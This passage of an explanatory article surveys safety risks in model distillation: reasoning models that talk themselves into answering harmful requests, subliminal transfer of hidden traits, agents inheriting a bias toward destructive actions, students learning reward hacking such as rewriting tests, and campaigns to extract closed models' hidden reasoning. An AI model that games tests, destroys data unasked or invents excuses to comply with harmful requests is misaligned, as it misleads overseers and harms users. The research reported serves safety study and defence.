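Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, measured how well this refusal behaviour survives later training on mathematics, science or code. They tested open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without trying to trick the models. A judge model rated each final answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe), with 2 as the threshold for failure. The failure rate was under 5% for the starting models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models built from them.

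The clearest case is s1.1-7B, which was made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that refuses harmful requests, on only 1,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek's distilled models also failed, but some of them started from base models and so may have lacked some safety training already. The problem isn't specific to distillation, since it also appeared in models that two groups, including Huan and colleagues, trained only by reinforcement learning.

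In its reasoning trace, a model often notes that a request is harmful, then assumes an innocent reason that the user never gave, and answers. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after "jailbreak", which means getting a model past its safety training. It appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the failures, depending on the model, so many failures have some other cause. The models could still recognise harmful requests. In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly identified the request as harmful in its trace, and when asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

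To test whether the excuses matter, Yong and Bach found two directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for complying with a request and one for perceiving it as harmful. In 102 cases of self-jailbreaking, they used these directions to measure compliance and perceived harm in s1.1-7B before and after the sentence containing the excuse. They then had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, and measured both again.

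| Sentence in the trace | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| With the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Strengthening the harm signal after an excuse made the model refuse more often, so the excuse seems to affect the answer. But s1.1-7B was already more likely to comply than its starting model before it generated any text. One possible reason is that the teacher set about solving all 1,000 problems in the training data, and stopping was never the right response. The student didn't copy the common excuses from the teacher, because none of them appears in s1.1's training traces.

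The failure rates may differ somewhat in ordinary use because Yong and Bach fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, which leaves a model little room to reject an excuse it has generated.

### Safety traces as a remedy

The simplest remedy is to turn off the long reasoning trace. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which Yong and Bach cite, introduced a training set of safety traces and found that reasoning models become much safer when forced to answer without thinking. That fits the self-jailbreaking account, since a model that writes no trace can't use one to justify a harmful answer. But turning off the trace gives up the ability that the training was meant to add.

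A better remedy is to train on traces of reasoning about safety. STAR-1, a dataset by Wang and colleagues (2025), has 1,000 such traces, in which a model considers a request in light of AI companies' published usage policies. Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled models on STAR-1 after their reasoning training, and found that it improved safety and preserved reasoning ability. Yong and Bach instead started again from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it on a mixture of s1.1's 1,000 examples and a random part of STAR-1. With 50 safety traces, under 5% of the mixture, the model refused over 95% of harmful requests, and its scores on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 didn't get worse. The safety traces could also make the model refuse harmless requests, which those two tests can't detect.

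About 37% of the reasoning traces behind the new model's safe answers still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway. An overseer who treats such excuses as a warning of a harmful answer would therefore get many false alarms.

It is unclear how the remedy scales. At the same ratio, a dataset the size of OpenThoughts3 would need about 60,000 safety traces, but a fixed number may be enough. Traces from another model also shift the student towards that model's style, which could make the student slightly less capable. On-policy distillation can avoid this, because the teacher can be a frozen copy of the student with safety instructions in its prompt.

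### Subliminal learning

Students can also pick up traits that the training text never mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. Their basic experiment, as *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it, has four steps:

1. The teacher gets an instruction such as "You love owls."
2. It continues short sequences of numbers, and the researchers discard every completion that contains anything else.
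3. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher trains on the remaining sequences by ordinary SFT, without the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often prefers owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) notes that the same group also passed traits through computer code and through reasoning traces for math problems, the kind of text that distillation datasets contain. Broadly misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* extends the result to ordinary prose, with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. An animal preference passed through faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences, and even through text that contradicted the preference.

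Demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Large reasoning datasets are even bigger, so this requirement offers little protection.

A shared starting model matters much more. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only when teacher and student came from the same or a closely related model, and they proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose that both start from the same parameters, and that the teacher's have since moved by a small amount Δ_T. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

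$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product on the right can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The student moves closer unless the product is zero.

An imaginary model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a trait can pass from teacher to student. The model's output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Raising the teacher's b by 1 also raises its number output by 1. The student is trained only on the higher number output. Raising either parameter would match that output, so training raises both equally, and the student's preference for owls increases. In a model from another family, the preference for owls might depend on a parameter that has no effect on numbers, and training on the same data would not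 change it.

The proof covers one small step in which the student matches the teacher's full outputs. Real students take thousands of steps on sampled text, so the proof shows which way the effect goes but not how large it is. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, whereas the owl teacher only has an instruction in its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) addresses the prompted case by treating the instruction as a direction added to the teacher's activations. It finds that students trained on a steered teacher's text always learn the direction but only sometimes show the trait.

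Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. According to a summary in *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an article by the security company Penligent, transfer in that work rose and then fell as the researchers added more parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. Transfer also depended on using the same surrounding prompt in training and testing. If these findings hold generally, large runs that update every parameter are at less risk than LoRA runs. The LoRA explanation is hard to check on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where transfer is reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

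### Agents that inherit a preference for deleting

Unlike a liking for owls, an agent's habits can do damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks such as reading files and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, such as "delete", "remove" and "clean". They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining plans, between 64 and 245 in each of three runs.

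In each of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student could either destroy something or choose a milder step like archiving it. One test recorded only the action the student planned. In another, the student acted over several turns in a simulated environment that carried out its commands.

Two control students separate the teacher's bias from the general effects of fine-tuning. One had a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the matched control, had a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the biased teacher, but with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

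| Model | Planned a destructive action first | Took a destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Part of the rise in the first column comes from the format of the teachers' plans rather than the bias. The plans were short and went straight to one action, and students that learned this format sometimes went straight to a destructive one. When the agents could investigate first, the controls came close to the untrained model, but the biased teacher's student remained 20 points above the matched control. The students nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

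The size of the effect is very uncertain. The 35.5% is the mean of three runs, which gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. When Dang and colleagues had another model audit the plans, it removed one of 1,200, and removing it raised the lowest run from 8.8% to 27.8%. The training also used LoRA, and the plans averaged about 11 words, so they were very different from long reasoning traces.

Dang and colleagues also tested a student from another family, Qwen2.5-7B. It planned a destructive action first on 25.5% of tasks, up from 16.2% before training. This rise of 9 points is weak evidence of transfer without a shared starting model, because the random control raised Llama's rate by 15 points although it had no bias to pass on. In a smaller test with shell commands, the Qwen student used its teacher's preferred command for changing file permissions on 45% of 20 tasks, up from zero. This is better evidence,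 though the only control in that test was a Llama model.

### Cheating traces that survive the filter

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that a program has to pass. A student can learn it from very few examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number game Countdown into a programming task in which the model can edit both its solution and the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an honest one. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as a developer normally would. About 190 of those (1.2%) were cheats.

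Without any SFT, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After SFT on the o4-mini solutions, several of the others also learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated right after SFT, so it would have passed a test for cheating at that point, but after reinforcement learning it cheated on 96% of problems. It nearly always overrode the test's check, one of the tricks o4-mini had used. A smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number instead.

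Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed under 20%. In sets of 2,000 examples, raising the share of cheats from 5% to 10% or 20% made three small models start cheating sooner, and two of them ended with higher cheating rates. So removing cheats helps, even if a filter misses some. Here a filter could have caught them all by checking each expression against the original numbers, but the developers' filter relied on a test that the model could rewrite.

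### Cheating learned from honest solutions

Removing every cheat may still not be enough. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with some test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong case specially, which counted as a hack. The experiment went as follows:

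1. The model wrote solutions under an instruction that encouraged it to pass the tests at any cost. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked many of them by hand. This left 146.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, including the reasoning, but with the instruction removed from the prompt.
4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

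The trained model hacked significantly more often than before. Training on the same solutions with the instruction left in the prompts made it hack less.

The student probably picked up the tendency from the teacher's reasoning. Every final program was an honest solution, but in half of the traces the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. In one trace it planned to go along with a wrong test, then wrote correct code anyway. SFT trains the student on all of that text. Because the prompt no longer includes the instruction, the student learns to think about satisfying the tests without being asked to.

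Some invented numbers show how this can outweigh the honest endings. A model's hacking rate is the chance that it considers a hack times the chance that it then goes through with it:

| | Considers a hack | Goes through with it | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Model A, after training | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Model B, before training | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Model B, after training | 90% | 40% | 36% |

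Training makes both models less likely to hack once they have considered it. Model A still hacks twice as often as before, because it considers hacking five times as often. Model B already considered hacking every time, so its hacking can only fall. The real results follow this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before training.

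The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal learning may have added to it. Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because in every model tested, removing the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. Training on the final programs without the traces would show how much the reasoning contributes, but the researchers didn't try this. They tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

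A similar problem occurs in reinforcement learning. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that reward hacking occurred in four of ten runs even though the researchers had removed every attempt that met their definition of a hack. The remaining data still included failed hacks and correct solutions that also tampered with the tests, and training reinforced both.

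### A trait that did not transfer

In July 2026 the San Francisco company CTGT reported that a student didn't take on its teacher's behaviour. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, refuses to answer many questions that are politically sensitive in China, or gives slanted answers. CTGT used it to teach finance to gpt-oss-120b and then looked for the same behaviour in the student. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS Doesn't Transfer Censorship*, by the company's founder, Cyril Gorlla, describes a test of 152 matched pairs of questions. One question in each pair is about China and the other is about something similar elsewhere. For example, a question about the famine of the Great Leap Forward is paired with one about the Holodomor, another famine. The pairing separates reluctance to discuss China from reluctance to discuss grim subjects in general.

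Four judge models scored how fully each answer dealt with the facts. Subtracting that score from 100 gives an avoidance score, which Penligent's article lists for each model:

| Model | Avoidance, China questions | Avoidance, matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120b taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

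Gorlla writes that every student stayed within one point of its starting model. In this table the taught student is 1.8 points from its starting model, but in the opposite direction from the teacher.

Gorlla points out that this result doesn't contradict the work on subliminal learning, because the teacher and student come from different model families. Other features of the experiment also made transfer unlikely. According to Penligent, DeepSeek wrote only a short hint at the point where the student's reasoning first went wrong. The student then continued by itself, and training covered about 100 tokens of its own text. None of the training material touched on China. The finance scores of gpt-oss-120b improved about as much with hints it wrote for itself as with DeepSeek's hints, which suggests that the teacher's words had little effect of any kind.

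Semafor adds in *Censorship in Chinese AI Models Can Be Undone, New Research Shows* that CTGT studied a single pair of models and didn't test safety behaviour. The result is reassuring for a company that uses a model from another family to correct mistakes in a narrow subject, but it doesn't cover SFT on a million complete traces or a Qwen student with a Qwen teacher. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student next.

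### What filtering can remove

A filter can remove behaviour that appears in the examples if it checks for the right thing. Independently rechecking the Countdown answers would have removed o4-mini's cheats, and a keyword filter removed nearly every destructive command from the agents' plans. Filtering math traces can't prevent a student from losing its refusals, because the traces contain nothing harmful to remove. The remedy is to add safety traces.

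Suspicious reasoning that ends in an honest answer is harder to deal with. A developer could drop every trace that mentions passing tests, and one researcher on the GPT-4o-mini experiment expected this to reduce the effect. But this filter would also drop traces with ordinary remarks about tests. Removing admitted shortcuts could also leave mostly unacknowledged ones, as discussed in the previous section.

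Subliminal traits are the hardest to filter out because no single example has to contain anything wrong. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) builds on earlier work in which a bias survived the removal of every explicit reference to it. None of the defences tested on that data worked reliably, even when the defender knew what to look for. Jürß and Liò try to find the topic of the bias by comparing the overall meaning of a dataset's responses with that of clean responses. Their method scored 0.83 when they knew which teacher had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Developers who choose their own teacher have this information, but someone who downloads a dataset of uncertain origin may not.

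A filter might even help transmit a trait. In the agent experiment, the keyword filter discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', and in one run it left plans for only 22 of the 60 safe tasks. The selection of remaining plans could itself carry information about the teacher. Dang and colleagues couldn't establish whether it did, and transfer also occurred in larger models whose filters kept most of the data.

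Developers therefore also need to test the models. Testing the teacher first can reveal a trait before it reaches the data, and using a teacher from a different model family than the student makes hidden transfer less likely. Comparing the student with its starting model shows what training changed, and a control student, like those in the agent experiment, helps show whether the teacher was responsible. The Countdown models had barely begun to cheat when SFT ended, so a developer who goes on to reinforcement learning has to repeat the tests afterwards.

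## Copying closed models through their reasoning

Most of the teachers described so far belonged to the developer who used them or were free to download. Many of the strongest models are closed, which means customers can send them requests and read the replies but can't get the parameters. The terms of use often forbid training another model on those replies. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, says Chinese competitors have done so anyway, using fake accounts to collect more than 200 million exchanges.

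### What makes distillation adversarial

The training is the same whether or not the teacher's owner agrees to it. DeepSeek owned the teacher of its six students, so it needed no permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Many open licences also let others train on a model's outputs.

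Adversarial distillation is done without that permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines it as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that it often involves breaking the terms of use or the licence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. A student who openly trained a small model on a few thousand Claude answers, against the terms of use, might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

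A company can also train on a closed model's outputs without sending the model any requests, by downloading a public dataset that contains them. SWE-Next, one of the agent datasets described earlier, includes trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### Why providers show summaries

OpenAI and Anthropic show users a summary of the reasoning trace and hide the trace itself, partly because it is valuable as training data. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a trace can contain information missing from the final answer, and the Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target. In the pencil problem, a summary might be "I worked out how many pencils she was short and rounded up to whole packs." This tells the user enough to check the answer but omits the wrong turn at 5 packs and the correction, which a student model would need to see to learn to correct itself.

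The other reason to hide raw traces is that they may contain text that breaks the provider's own policies. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against training a model hard to keep its trace within set rules, because the model can learn to hide its intentions. It suggests having a second model write a summary that is fit to show users. The provider can still monitor the raw trace, but outside overseers lose evidence they could have used.

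### What a hidden trace is worth

In November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study that measured how much more cyber capability a student model gained from its teacher's exact reasoning traces. The baseline was what a user normally sees, which is final responses, reasoning summaries and the teacher's interactions with tools. Every run started from the same pretrained student. The training tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report on the study.

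| Stage of training | Computation allowed per answer | Better student |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | Not broken down | Usually the one with exact traces |
| After further reinforcement learning | The highest budget tested | The one with exact traces |
| After further reinforcement learning | Lower budgets | The one with visible content only |

News reports differ on the last two rows. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the advantage of exact traces persisted at "higher inference budgets", which sounds like a general result. OKDIARIO reports more specifically that the advantage persisted only at the maximum budget, and that the other student did better below it.

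OpenAI concluded that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The study supports this conclusion for developers who stop at SFT or can afford the largest budget for every answer. Developers who plan to use reinforcement learning and then run the model at ordinary cost might be better off with the visible material. They can get that material as ordinary customers, so hiding traces doesn't protect against this kind of copying.

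The reversal fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model's score after SFT was a poor guide to its score after subsequent reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lets a student develop its own way of reasoning, which could make up for traces it never saw. The student trained on exact traces may also have learned to write long traces like its teacher's, which help only when it has enough tokens to finish them. OpenAI's comparison doesn't test either explanation.

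Open experiments have found a much larger gap after SFT alone. Ren and colleagues' largest Qwen student scored almost four times as high on AIME when trained on full traces as when trained on only worked summaries and answers. OpenAI's baseline was probably more informative, because an observer can often guess an agent's reasoning from its tool calls, such as which file it opened and which test it ran next. In contest mathematics, nearly all of the information about the teacher's reasoning is in the trace.

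Concealment is also imperfect, since both independent researchers and, by Anthropic's account, several distillers have recovered hidden reasoning from closed models.

### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026. Anthropic named three Chinese companies and put the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
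|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, to supply the reward for another model's reinforcement learning. These requests would count as adversarial distillation by OpenAI's definition, even though the other model need not train on any text Claude wrote.

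In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September the alleged total was far higher, and Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven companies, giving totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, counting May to July as 92 days.

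| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | SFT data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Answering its own customers, and training data |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Answering some of its customers, and training data |
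| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Cleaning traces, grading outputs, writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Rerunning its customers' sessions to make training data |

Of the other two companies, SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which would let it collect what customers sent and received.

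Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as the work of their own models. Over one ten-day period, it says, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way through 5,380 accounts. Some requests contained private material, including surveillance records of a single person, uploaded by a user Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. A request relayed by DeepSeek exposed live credentials for a Russian government database. If Anthropic's claims are accurate, both companies' customers have grounds for complaint, regardless of whether distillation itself is acceptable.

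Alibaba's 151 million exchanges can't be compared directly with the 1.2 million training examples in OpenThoughts3, because an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one task and a developer might discard most of what it collects. Small totals may also matter more than they seem to. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are few beside the 800,000 examples it made for R1's students, but *s1* and *LIMO* got large gains in mathematics from about 1,000 good examples. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

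OpenAI's main public case, which it reported on 30 September, is a smaller campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, activity began at a low level on 1 July, then jumped to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the 16,000 requests were attempts and did not necessarily succeed. They average about four per user, which would make each account look harmless by itself. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, each account sent more than 800 exchanges a day.

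Google made a similar complaint in February, when it reported a single campaign that sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

### The evidence and the replies

These accusations combine four claims that need different evidence: that someone collected a large number of outputs, that a particular company was behind it, that the company trained on the outputs, and that the training improved its model. Providers have good evidence for the first claim in their own records, but each later claim is harder to prove than the one before it.

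To identify the companies, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced some of the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, that metadata from other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans. This is a reasonable basis for the "high confidence" Anthropic claims, but outsiders can't check it without the underlying records. Shared resellers also make it harder to tell which company sent a request. For example, one pool of accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

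OpenAI was more cautious, attributing a core cluster of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but saying it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all of it. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that month that he couldn't yet judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI in this way. Moonshot's denial came before both September reports and concerned how one model was made, so it doesn't address the later claims about fraudulent accounts and relayed requests.

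On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the US allegations had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That description of distillation is accurate, and Anthropic says much the same, but it does not settle whether the companies used false identities and stolen payment details to get the outputs.

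### Why similar text is weak evidence

A finished model's output might show what a company trained it on when account records can't. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes how researchers at the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, MATS Research and the security company Snyk looked for signs of distillation in open-weight models. They asked each model 90 questions and supplied the first few words of a closed model's reasoning. Kimi K3 in particular continued much as the closed models had, and for certain prompts its text was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither a DeepSeek model nor Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines, resembled Claude in this way.

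The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 could have picked up the style from public datasets and web pages, which contain a lot of text from Claude and OpenAI's models that a developer can train on without knowing where it came from. It could also have picked up the style from a third model that had learned from Claude or an OpenAI model. In addition, giving any model the opening words of a trace makes it more likely to continue in that trace's style.

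How much a match should count depends on how often models would match without distillation. If D stands for distillation and S for similar text, the odds change as follows:

$$\frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(\text{not } D \mid S)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to have been distilled or not, and 80% of distilled models would show the similarity. If only 10% of other models would show it, a match raises the odds of distillation to 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If 40% of other models would show it because text from closed models is so common online, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

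Two models without the similarity are far too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth. The DeepSeek result also casts doubt on using this test to clear a company. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of training on Claude's reasoning, so either that model didn't train on much of it or the test can miss distillation. Similar text is a good reason to investigate a model, and it would be stronger evidence if account records pointed to the same company and the same teacher model.

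### Defences

Providers try to stop the collection of outputs, and failing that, to make the outputs less useful for training.

#### Finding the accounts

A single request made for distillation usually looks like ordinary use. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing can link the accounts.

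Resellers make distillation requests harder to detect by mixing them with those of unrelated customers, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. After a ban, the requests often resume from other accounts. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the requests soon resumed from a second pool. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can close them together, and it asks some users to prove their identity. Honest customers also face stricter checks, because Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, whose access routes distillers most often exploited.

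OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO, and shares warning signs with other providers, which matters because distillers can switch providers. Anthropic reports that Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity work from Claude Fable, its strongest generally available model, and gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's staff then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

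#### Protecting the trace

OpenAI also trains its models to refuse to reveal their hidden reasoning, and runs classifiers that check both requests and outputs for attempts to extract it. To test these measures, it used automated attacks that adapted to the system's responses. OKDIARIO gives the average success rates:

| Reasoning that the attack targeted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
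|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a large improvement, but campaigns of this size could still collect many traces. If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, a million attempts would yield 2,000 traces, twice as many as *s1* used. Protecting the trace therefore works best together with limits on how many requests one organisation can make.

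Showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning is the simplest protection, because it leaves them no trace to copy. Anthropic says that having Claude summarise its reasoning makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. Bhambri and colleagues' experiment with R1's traces mostly supports this. Readers in the experiment also preferred the summaries, so this defence has a benefit for many users as well as a drawback.

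#### Altering the trace

A provider that wants to show full traces can instead change them so that they teach a student less. One approach adjusts the teacher's choice of tokens. The provider uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and estimates how much each possible next token would harm that student if it trained on it. It adds this estimate to the teacher's raw scores before drawing a token:

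$$\pi'(v) \propto \exp(z_v + \lambda\,\Delta_v)$$

Here z is the teacher's raw score for token v, Δ is the estimated harm to the student, and λ sets the strength of the change. Suppose the teacher would write "so" with probability 50%, "thus" with 40% and something else with 10%. If the estimated harm is 1 for "thus" and 0 for the others, and λ is 1, then "thus" becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as likely relative to the rest. The new probabilities are about 30%, 64% and 6%. A reader would hardly notice a "thus" in place of a "so", but thousands of such choices could make the text poor training data.

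The changes have to be targeted, or they can make the model worse for the provider's customers while barely hindering copying. In one test, a teacher scored 72% on MMLU, and a student trained on its ordinary traces reached up to 52%. Making the teacher's choices more random lowered the teacher's score by about 4 points and left the student's largely unchanged.

Damaging the order of the steps harms the student much more. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment, shuffling all the steps wiped out the gain from training. But a customer can't follow a shuffled trace. A good defence would need to do similar harm while keeping the trace coherent. Newer methods try to do this by changing only the few points where the reasoning could branch. Some defences that work against SFT fail once the student goes through reinforcement learning.

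### How much it explains Chinese progress

The dispute matters for policy because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. If Chinese companies build strong models without those chips, the restrictions look ineffective. Anthropic replies that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, and so does not prove that clever engineering can make up for missing chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, also treats distillation as a response to the shortage of computing power caused by export controls.

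The accusations go back to R1. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had copied one of OpenAI's models to build it. Published accounts give reason to doubt that copying explains most of R1's ability, since R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher and its traces supplied R1's cold start. However, R1-Zero started from a base model, and the web pages used in pretraining may include text from other companies' models. Zhipu and DeepSeek have both since described training their own specialists by reinforcement learning and merging them. The companies could still have used Claude's outputs at other points, and they have little reason to publish that.

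Small students rarely match their teachers, and how much SFT adds depends on what the starting model already knows. A company therefore needs a strong base model before a million Claude traces can help it much. With one, the traces could save months of work on hard tasks, particularly for agents, where a developer otherwise has to build thousands of working environments. Reinforcement learning could then improve the student further. The phrase "in significant part" is consistent with all of this, but also with very different estimates of how much distillation contributed.

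Training the same model twice, with and without the collected outputs, would measure their effect directly. The accused companies could do this, but Anthropic's reports contain no such comparison, and outsiders lack the data to run one.

Anthropic also argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. For SFT the requirement is modest. Imagine a model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trains once on 10 million traces of 10,000 tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, this takes

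$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{11} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

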